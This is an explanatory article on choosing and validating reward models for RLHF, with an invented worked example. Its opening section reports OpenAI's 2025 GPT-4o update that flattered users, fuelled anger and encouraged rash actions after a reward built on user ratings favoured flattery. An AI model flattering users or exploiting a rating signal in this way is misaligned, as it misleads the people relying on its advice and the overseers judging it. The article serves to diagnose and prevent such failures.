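On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

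The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard test sets and an A/B test with a small number of users. Both looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, already discouraged it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the update, which it later described as the wrong call.

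The A/B test involved people, but it was not independent of the training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and it had just added the same kind of rating to the reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, both the training and the test will favour flattery, and testing with more users would only have increased confidence in the wrong result. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

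OpenAI's account of its own mistake gives no figures for any of the tests and doesn't establish how much the new reward contributed. It also doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it can't show that testers' doubts are usually right. Turning a doubt into a test is better than giving every uneasy tester a veto, which would probably block many good policies. In this case, a few hundred prompts in which the user is mistaken, angry or about to do something rash would have shown whether the new version agreed with users more often than the old one did.

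OpenAI later made a similar change. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions earlier and comment on them directly.

### Whose preferences count

A win rate averages over raters, so it depends on who they are. Suppose 70% of the raters use the policy for work and prefer A to B 60% of the time. The other 30% want personal advice and prefer A only 35% of the time. A wins 52.5% of all votes. If the two groups were the same size, it would win 47.5%, and the developer would choose B. The right weight for each group depends on whom the policy is for, so collecting more votes can't determine it.

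Developers can at least make the choice visible by recording who the raters are, weighting them to match the expected users and reporting the result for each large group. Each group needs its own sample, so detecting a 55% win rate in each of two groups takes about 1,560 votes in total. Weighting by users can still leave a small group badly served, and a simple vote counts one rater's mild preference for A as much as another's serious harm from it. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in April 2025, when it said that a single default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

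Raters sometimes disagree because of mistakes rather than different preferences. In the programming task of Wen, Zhong and colleagues, every program was either right or wrong, yet the correlation between two people's judgements was only 0.63. More time, better tools or a discussion should reduce this kind of disagreement. If raters still disagree, they probably want different things, and the developer has to decide between them or let users choose. The studies of personal preferences described earlier suggest that current tests are a poor guide to serving each user separately.

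Reward models also have leanings that come from their base models rather than from raters. Besides the split between relationships and achievement described earlier, Christian and colleagues found a difference in moral vocabulary. On prompts about the best things in life, Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

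The two families' leanings differ in degree. Among the ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based models had on average five about relationships and none about achievement or freedom. Llama-based models had on average 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement or freedom, so they also favoured relationships overall. Two public reward models, one from each family, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Their training method was designed to preserve the base model's language abilities, and may have preserved its leanings too.

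Christian and colleagues did not train policies, so it is unclear how much of this would appear in the answers users read. A developer with finalists from different base models can check by including questions about work, family, duty and freedom in the human comparison. A random sample of ordinary requests will contain too few such questions to show a difference.

### Checks that reach past quick votes

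The cheapest way to check whether people approve answers because they are correct is to use tasks with verifiable answers. The developer has people judge answers that a program has already checked, then compares how often they approve wrong answers from each policy. Detecting a rise as large as the one from 46.7% to 70.2% at 80% power would take only about 65 wrong answers per policy, while detecting a rise from 45% to 55% would take about 390. This test directly measures whether a policy has become more misleading, but only on questions with known answers. A policy whose mathematical arguments are honest may still produce flattering answers when users ask for advice.

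Experts with time and tools can judge work that has no answer key. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on the decisions of European executives, concludes that human evaluation is the best method for open-ended tasks. It also warns that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that newer models are difficult to add once the original experts are no longer available. Expert judgement therefore works best when the same experts compare a few finalists at the same time.

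Experts don't have to judge every pair. Boyeau and colleagues point out that PPI can combine a few expert labels with many quick votes from crowd workers, which take the place of the model's judgements. Suppose B wins 56% of 2,000 quick votes. On another 200 pairs, judged by both groups, B wins 57% of the quick votes but only 49% of the expert ones. With λ = 1, the corrected win rate is 56 − (57 − 49) = 48%. If experts and crowd workers agree on 80% of the pairs, the standard error is about 3.3 points. B's apparent lead is therefore no longer a reason to choose it, though this doesn't prove that B is worse.

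Later outcomes come closest to what serves people. The developer can ask users a week later whether the code still works or whether they regret a purchase, and compare answers across users randomly assigned to different policies. Such results arrive slowly, many users won't reply, and much besides the policy affects what happens to them. The developer also has to choose the outcome carefully. Frequent use can mislead, because in the sycophancy experiments people wanted to return to the model that gave them worse advice.

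Written standards help with harmful responses that raters tend to like. Evaluators can turn a rule such as "do not endorse a claim that the user has got wrong" into a set of prompts and a marking guide. Raters then judge whether each response follows the rule instead of which one they prefer. This shows how well a policy follows the rule, but not whether the rule is good. The rule has no effect on selection until someone builds the test, as the GPT-4o update showed.

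### When quick preferences are enough

Developers can reasonably reply that most requests don't need such elaborate checks. Someone who asks for a friendlier email, a shorter paragraph or a birthday poem can see the whole result and knows what they wanted. Their immediate preference is close to the target, and an expert's opinion might be further from it. OpenAI still regards user ratings as useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

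This argument holds when raters can see everything that matters, can judge it in the time they have, and resemble the people who will use the response. The benefit must also be immediate, because raters can't report consequences that haven't happened yet. The argument is weaker for factual questions, code, medical or financial advice, personal conflicts, and agent work that raters can't see. It is also weaker after heavy optimisation, even on simple requests, because the policy may have learned what raters prefer when they judge quickly.

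A developer can test whether quick votes are good enough for a particular kind of request. Raters judge 200 pairs of responses quickly, and other raters judge the same pairs with no time limit and permission to look things up. A third group should repeat the quick judgement, to show how many votes change just because different people cast them. If the slower judgements change few votes beyond that number, and those changes favour neither policy, quick votes are good enough for that kind of request. The developer should repeat the test as usage changes. OpenAI noted after the failed update that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before, and its tests had not kept up.

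## A complete selection worked through with numbers

The team and figures in this example are invented, but the published studies it cites are real. A team is about to train its chat model with RLOO and needs a reward model. It has trained reward models from the policy's own base model at three learning rates, with two seeds each, and saved four checkpoints from each of the six runs, for a total of 24 candidates. The team has 2,000 validation pairs, each from a different prompt, enough compute for six full policy training runs, and enough money for 1,600 human comparisons.

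### The rules, written first

Before scoring any candidate, the team writes down how it will choose.

| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Drop candidates that trail the most accurate one by more than 2.85 standard errors |
| Spread and length | Drop candidates with a reward spread below 0.30 or a forecast of more than 120 extra tokens per response |
| Best-of-n | Rank by average gain at n = 256 under two gold models of different lineages, and take the best candidate from each of the two best runs |
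| Training | Train three policies per finalist, up to 20 nats from the start, and compare the earliest checkpoints whose gold scores are not measurably below the best |
| People and tasks | Choose the finalist whose policies win more votes, unless they lose more than 1 point on verifiable tasks |
| Final check | Release the new policy only if people prefer it to the current one on 400 unused prompts |

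The plan states how hard the team will optimise and which policy checkpoints it will compare. The choice of checkpoints alone can determine which reward model wins. In one experiment by Raychev and colleagues, a policy trained with a fine-tuned judge peaked at a rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the judge was at 542. The fine-tuned judge therefore wins on the best checkpoints but loses on the last ones, so a team that hadn't specified which to use could choose the result it preferred after seeing the ratings.

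The fictional team uses each prompt in only one stage. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) separates its prompts similarly, with 34,994 for training, 512 for validation and 2,000 for final results. It also applies the same checkpoint rule to every method, based on the reward model's own scores for 32 responses to each of 128 fixed prompts every 25 steps. The team can't detect overoptimisation from those scores, so it uses gold models instead.

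### Accuracy: from 24 candidates to eight

The team names the runs A to F and numbers their checkpoints 1 to 4.

| Run | Learning rate | 1: half an epoch | 2: one epoch | 3: one and a half | 4: two epochs | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 68.1% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.3% | A4 |
| B | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 67.6% | 69.9% | 70.8% | 71.2% | B4 |
| C | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 70.4% | 72.6% | 72.9% | 73.1% | C2, C3, C4 |
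| D | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 70.6% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 73.6% | D2, D3, D4 |
| E | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 69.3% | 69.8% | 68.7% | 67.4% | – |
| F | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 68.8% | 70.1% | 69.0% | 67.9% | – |

D4 is the most accurate candidate, and the team compares the others with it on the same pairs. D4 and B4 differ on 320 pairs, with D4 right on 184 and B4 on 136. The standard error of the lead is √320, or 17.9 pairs, so D4's lead of 48 pairs is 2.68 standard errors and the team keeps B4. A3 trails D4 by 52 pairs, or 2.91 standard errors, and the team drops it.

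With a limit of 2.85, the team would discard the truly best candidate only if one of the 23 others beat it by that much by chance. The probability of this is at most 0.22% for each of them, so the total is at most about 5%. The usual limit of 1.96 would also have removed A4 and B4, but with a greater risk of discarding the best candidate.

### Spread and length: from eight to five

The team samples 16 responses from the current policy for each of 300 prompts, scores them with all eight candidates and normalises the scores. It then divides the covariance between length and score by the standard deviation of length to forecast the change in length.

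The team converts this figure into tokens using its previous reward model, which had a value of 0.10 and made responses 80 tokens longer. A recipe in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* also uses a past change to the same training setup to calibrate the size of a forecast. The minimum reward spread is 0.30, half the previous model's spread of 0.60.

| Candidate | Reward spread | Length forecast | Expected change in tokens | Result |
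|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4 | 0.22 | 0.04 | +32 | Dropped |
| B4 | 0.24 | 0.05 | +40 | Dropped |
| C2 | 0.46 | 0.09 | +72 | Kept |
| C3 | 0.49 | 0.12 | +96 | Kept |
| C4 | 0.51 | 0.20 | +160 | Dropped |
| D2 | 0.44 | 0.08 | +64 | Kept |
| D3 | 0.48 | 0.11 | +88 | Kept |
| D4 | 0.52 | 0.14 | +112 | Kept |

More than three quarters of the variance in A4's and B4's scores comes from differences between prompts. C4 might be usable with a length penalty, but C3 comes from the same run and doesn't need one.

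### Best-of-n: the most accurate candidate loses

The five remaining candidates score 256 responses to each of 500 new prompts. The table shows the gain in gold score over an ordinary response, in standard deviations.

| Candidate | Gold model 1, n = 16 | Gold model 2, n = 16 | Gold model 1, n = 256 | Gold model 2, n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 1.19 |
| C3 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
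| D2 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| D3 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| D4 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.98 |

D4 has the highest accuracy and the largest gains at n = 16, but the smallest gains at n = 256. Under the plan, the team goes by the result at n = 256 because it is closer to how they will use the reward model. Best-of-256 moves the policy at most 4.5 nats, and training will move it up to 20, so D4 falls behind well before the planned amount of optimization.

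The sizes of the gaps also favor C3. D4 leads C3 in accuracy by 14 pairs, but the two differ on 240 pairs, so the lead is only 0.9 standard errors. At n = 256, D4 trails C3 by an average of 0.26, with a standard error of 0.05, and it trails under both gold models.

Raychev and colleagues found a real case of this kind while training a generative reward model. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% at step 250 to 82.3% at step 300, but the step-250 checkpoint produced the better policy. Their gold model came from the same Qwen3 family as the candidates, so the finding is weaker than it would be with gold models from other families.

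The team's rule could still be wrong about D4, since best-of-n doesn't always predict the result of training. Testing D4 as well would take three more runs, and the team has compute for only six.

C3 and D3 become the finalists. C2 has a slightly higher average than D3, but it comes from the same run as C3 and probably makes many of the same errors, so the team would learn less from training with C2 and C3.

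### Training and human votes

Full training runs are worth doing even when finalists look alike. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B with two generative reward models whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three tests. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. Gemini 3 Pro graded the reward models' reasons on one test and rated them unsound for 59% of correct choices by the model used to train the policy that collapsed, compared with 40% for the other. A developer choosing between generative reward models should therefore check their reasons as well as their accuracy.

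The fictional team trains three policies with each finalist, and the training runs differ only in the finalist and the seed. Raters then compare the two finalists' policies blind on 1,200 prompts, 400 for each seed.

| | C3 | D3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score, by seed | 1.66, 1.57, 1.63 | 1.55, 1.49, 1.46 |
| Verifiable tasks, by seed (61.0 before training) | 62.4, 61.6, 62.3 | 61.9, 60.8, 61.5 |
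| Average change in length | +105 tokens | +92 tokens |
| Votes won | 495 (55%) | 405 (45%) |

A quarter of the comparisons are ties, which leaves 900 votes. C3 wins 55% of them, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 58.3%, and its policies win with all three seeds. If 100 extra tokens raise the log-odds of winning by 0.15, adjusting for length lowers C3's share by only half a point. C3 also leads by 0.7 points on the verifiable tasks, but the standard error is 0.4, so these tasks can't separate the finalists. Confirming a difference of that size would take about eight runs per candidate. Neither finalist exceeds the 1-point loss limit, so C3 wins on votes.

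A plan for human votes has to allow for ties. In a blind comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of human raters called a tie in about 41% of comparisons. At that rate, 1,200 comparisons would leave about 710 votes after removing ties, fewer than the 780 needed to detect a 55% win rate with 80% power.

The team uses its last 400 comparisons to test the C3 policy with the highest gold score against the current policy on the unused prompts. The C3 policy wins 186 of 300 votes, or 62%, with an interval from 56.5% to 67.5%, so the team releases it.

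### Rules for conflicting signals

The same plan needs an answer for other conflicts that could have come up.

| Conflict | What decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against best-of-n | Best-of-n near the planned strength | It is closer to the intended use |
| One gold model against the other | People, on prompts where the candidates pick different responses | At least one gold model is wrong there |
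| Gold models against people | People, after a check for length | The gold models only stand in for people |
| People against verifiable tasks | A loss of more than 1 point on the tasks rules a finalist out | People can prefer convincing wrong answers |

Evidence from closer to the intended use should take priority only if the difference it shows is larger than the noise. A 51% win rate from 100 votes is no reason to go against two gold models that clearly agree.

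The last rule suits a team that releases the policy straight after this training. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, RLHF raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on Arena-Hard from 71.7 to 89.9 but lowered its IFEval score from 66.3 to 45.5. The developers accepted the drop because a later training stage was to reward following instructions exactly. That stage raised the IFEval score substantially and lowered the Arena-Hard score slightly. A team with a similar plan can allow a temporary drop, but it should state in advance which later stage must reverse it and by how much.

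### If the reward model is only for best-of-16

If the team only wants to pick the best of 16 responses, the choice changes to D4. Reward spread and forecasts of training no longer matter, so A4, B4 and C4 are candidates again, but none of them beats D4 at n = 16. D4's average gain is 0.96 and C3's is 0.915, with a standard error of 0.025 for the difference. That lead could be chance, but D4 is also more accurate, and accuracy predicts best-of-n results well across many reward models.

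A team in this position can also consider public reward models from other lineages. It should measure gains within each prompt, as the table above does, because a judge's scores can correlate well overall and still be a poor guide to which response to a given prompt is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) covers judges with this problem, whose scores mostly reflect differences between prompts.

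The team can use its human comparisons only on prompts where D4 and C3 pick different responses. If it later raises n to 256, it has to choose a checkpoint again.

### If there is no money for human votes

Without votes, the team would still choose C3. Its policies lead D3's by 0.12 in gold score, about three standard errors, and the results on the verifiable tasks also lean toward C3. The team could then say that two gold models score the new policy higher, but it wouldn't know whether people prefer it.

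A second judge can considerably weaken a result. In seven of eight settings, the gold model of Raychev and colleagues rated policies trained with judges that answer immediately higher than those trained with judges that reason first. When another judge compared the best policies from two of these settings, it chose the policy trained with an immediate-answer judge in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

Model judges may also overstate how often people would notice a difference. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, the majority of four model judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%. People preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%. People called more ties, but when they had a preference, they chose the trained policy about as often as the model judges did. The study was small and its raters were not experts.

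Someone on the team should still read about 50 responses from each policy. In one setting studied by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of a policy's stories began with the same line at the point where the policy was rated highest. A reader would notice that within minutes, even if the gold score were high.

### If no candidate passes

Suppose the new policy had won only 153 of the last 300 votes. That is 51%, with an interval from 45% to 57%, so the team would keep its current policy. Lowering the threshold after seeing the result would make the final check pointless. The team could test a shorter training run or best-of-16, but either test would need new prompts and new votes.

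The stage at which candidates fail suggests what to repair. If they all have low spread, the team can add preference pairs made from the policy's own responses. If they all favour long responses, it can balance the training pairs by length or add a length penalty. If every gold score falls at high n, the next reward model probably needs more data or a larger base model.

The prompts may also be at fault. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried several sets of prompts with the same reward model in *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon. With prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Unfiltered prompts from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness damaged coding and instruction following. For the final run, they removed examples with missing or otherwise degenerate responses from that dataset and used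 the remaining 75,815 prompts.

### The selection record

A good record lets someone outside the team repeat the decision and disagree with it. It should contain:

- the dated plan, with every later change and the reason for it;
- all 24 candidates, including the dropped ones, with their training settings, seeds and data;
- the result for every validation pair;
- the sampled responses, with the scores from every candidate and gold model, and the exact versions of those models;
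- training settings and results for all six policies, including any failed runs;
- the votes, ties, rater instructions and prompts from the human comparisons;
- the reason for the choice, the evidence against it, and the conditions under which it expires.

In the example, the evidence against C3 includes D4's higher accuracy and the decision not to train with D4. The record should also include C3's increase in response length, which is about 105 tokens.

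*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* is a good example of such a record. The researchers wrote numerical criteria for their follow-up experiments before running them, and listed the hypotheses that failed as well as those that held. They changed the design four times after writing the original plan and explained each change. In one case, they discarded every measurement based on responses they had sampled without the chat template. They kept all the published numbers in one file, with the script and output file each number came from.

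### How published reports choose

Recent open reports describe simpler selections. *Nemotron-Cascade* relied mainly on RewardBench, where its Qwen2.5-based reward models scored from about 92 with 7 billion parameters to 95 with 72 billion. Low-scoring reward models usually led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring one didn't always produce the best policy. The paper attributes this partly to the benchmark and partly to variation between RLHF runs.

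*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trained a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters and tracked its scores on two public tests and an internal validation set. All three scores improved steadily throughout training. Tracking them is a reasonable way to check for a broken run, but it doesn't identify the best checkpoint to train with.

Chang and colleagues used a public reward model based on Qwen3 to train a policy from another family, GLM-4.5-Air. The policy's win rate on difficult Arena-Hard prompts rose from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. The other benchmarks they monitored during the run moved by at most 1.3 points. A mismatched reward model can therefore be useful, although the experiment doesn't show whether one from the policy's own lineage would have done better. They also put RLHF last, which limits how long the policy trains against a reward it can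 exploit. They released the policy from iteration 29, but in describing this stage they give no rule for stopping there.

### When to select again

C3 was the best choice for one starting policy, one set of prompts, one algorithm and one optimisation strength. If any of these changes, the team should check the choice again.

Suppose the team replaces its starting policy six months later and C3's length forecast rises from 0.12 to 0.19, or 152 extra tokens. C3 then fails a test it had passed. The accuracies on the old validation pairs still hold, so the team can start again from the eight candidates that passed the first stage, but it should run the later stages in full.

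The best time to stop training can change with policy size, even within one model family. With the same 4-billion-parameter judge, Raychev and colleagues saw the gold rating peak around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy and around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter one. A team that reused the smaller policy's stopping point would have trained the larger policy about 190 steps past its peak.

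New prompts can be just as disruptive. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or made it collapse. In early experiments, including mathematics prompts in RLHF lowered the score on a mathematics competition test by 2%. When people start using a product for something new, the team should collect validation pairs from those requests and repeat the selection from the first stage.

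A recipe often remains useful longer than a particular choice. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the RLHF data, generative reward model and length adjustments from Nemotron 3 Nano with a different policy. It did have to change one setting from its developers' previous recipe, and trained the policy only with a reasoning step. Training both with and without that step had slightly improved some results but badly damaged instruction following.

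The second and third stages need to be reconsidered if the algorithm or the KL penalty changes. With GRPO, for example, the spread threshold would be much less useful.
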